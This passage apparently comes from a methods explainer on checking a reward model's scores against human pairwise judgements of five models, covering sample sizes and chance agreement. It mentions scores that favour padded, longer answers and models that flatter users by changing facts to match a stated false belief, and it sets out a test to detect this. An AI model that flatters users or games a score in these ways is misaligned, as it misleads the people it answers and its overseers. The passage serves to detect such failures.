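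Five models make ten pairs, so collecting 40 human judgements per pair takes 400 in total. Forty judgements are just about enough to distinguish a 65–35 split from an even one. A score unrelated to human preferences would match the whole human ranking by chance one time in 120. If the rankings differ, the pairs in the wrong order show what to fix. For example, if a padded model wrongly scores above the original, that suggests the score favours length.

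More judgements per model don't make up for having too few kinds of model. Ma and colleagues' correlations had this weakness, even though they measured the accuracy of each of their six reward models to within about three percentage points. Some extreme merges are therefore worth adding, because a search may go well beyond its starting experts, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong.

Two kinds of error need a separate test. People will notice missing safety behaviour only if the prompts include dangerous requests, and people who enjoy flattery may agree with a score that rewards it. To test for flattery, the developer can ask each model the same factual question twice, once as a user who states the correct belief and once as a user who states a false one. The facts in the answer should stay the same, whichever answer the user prefers.
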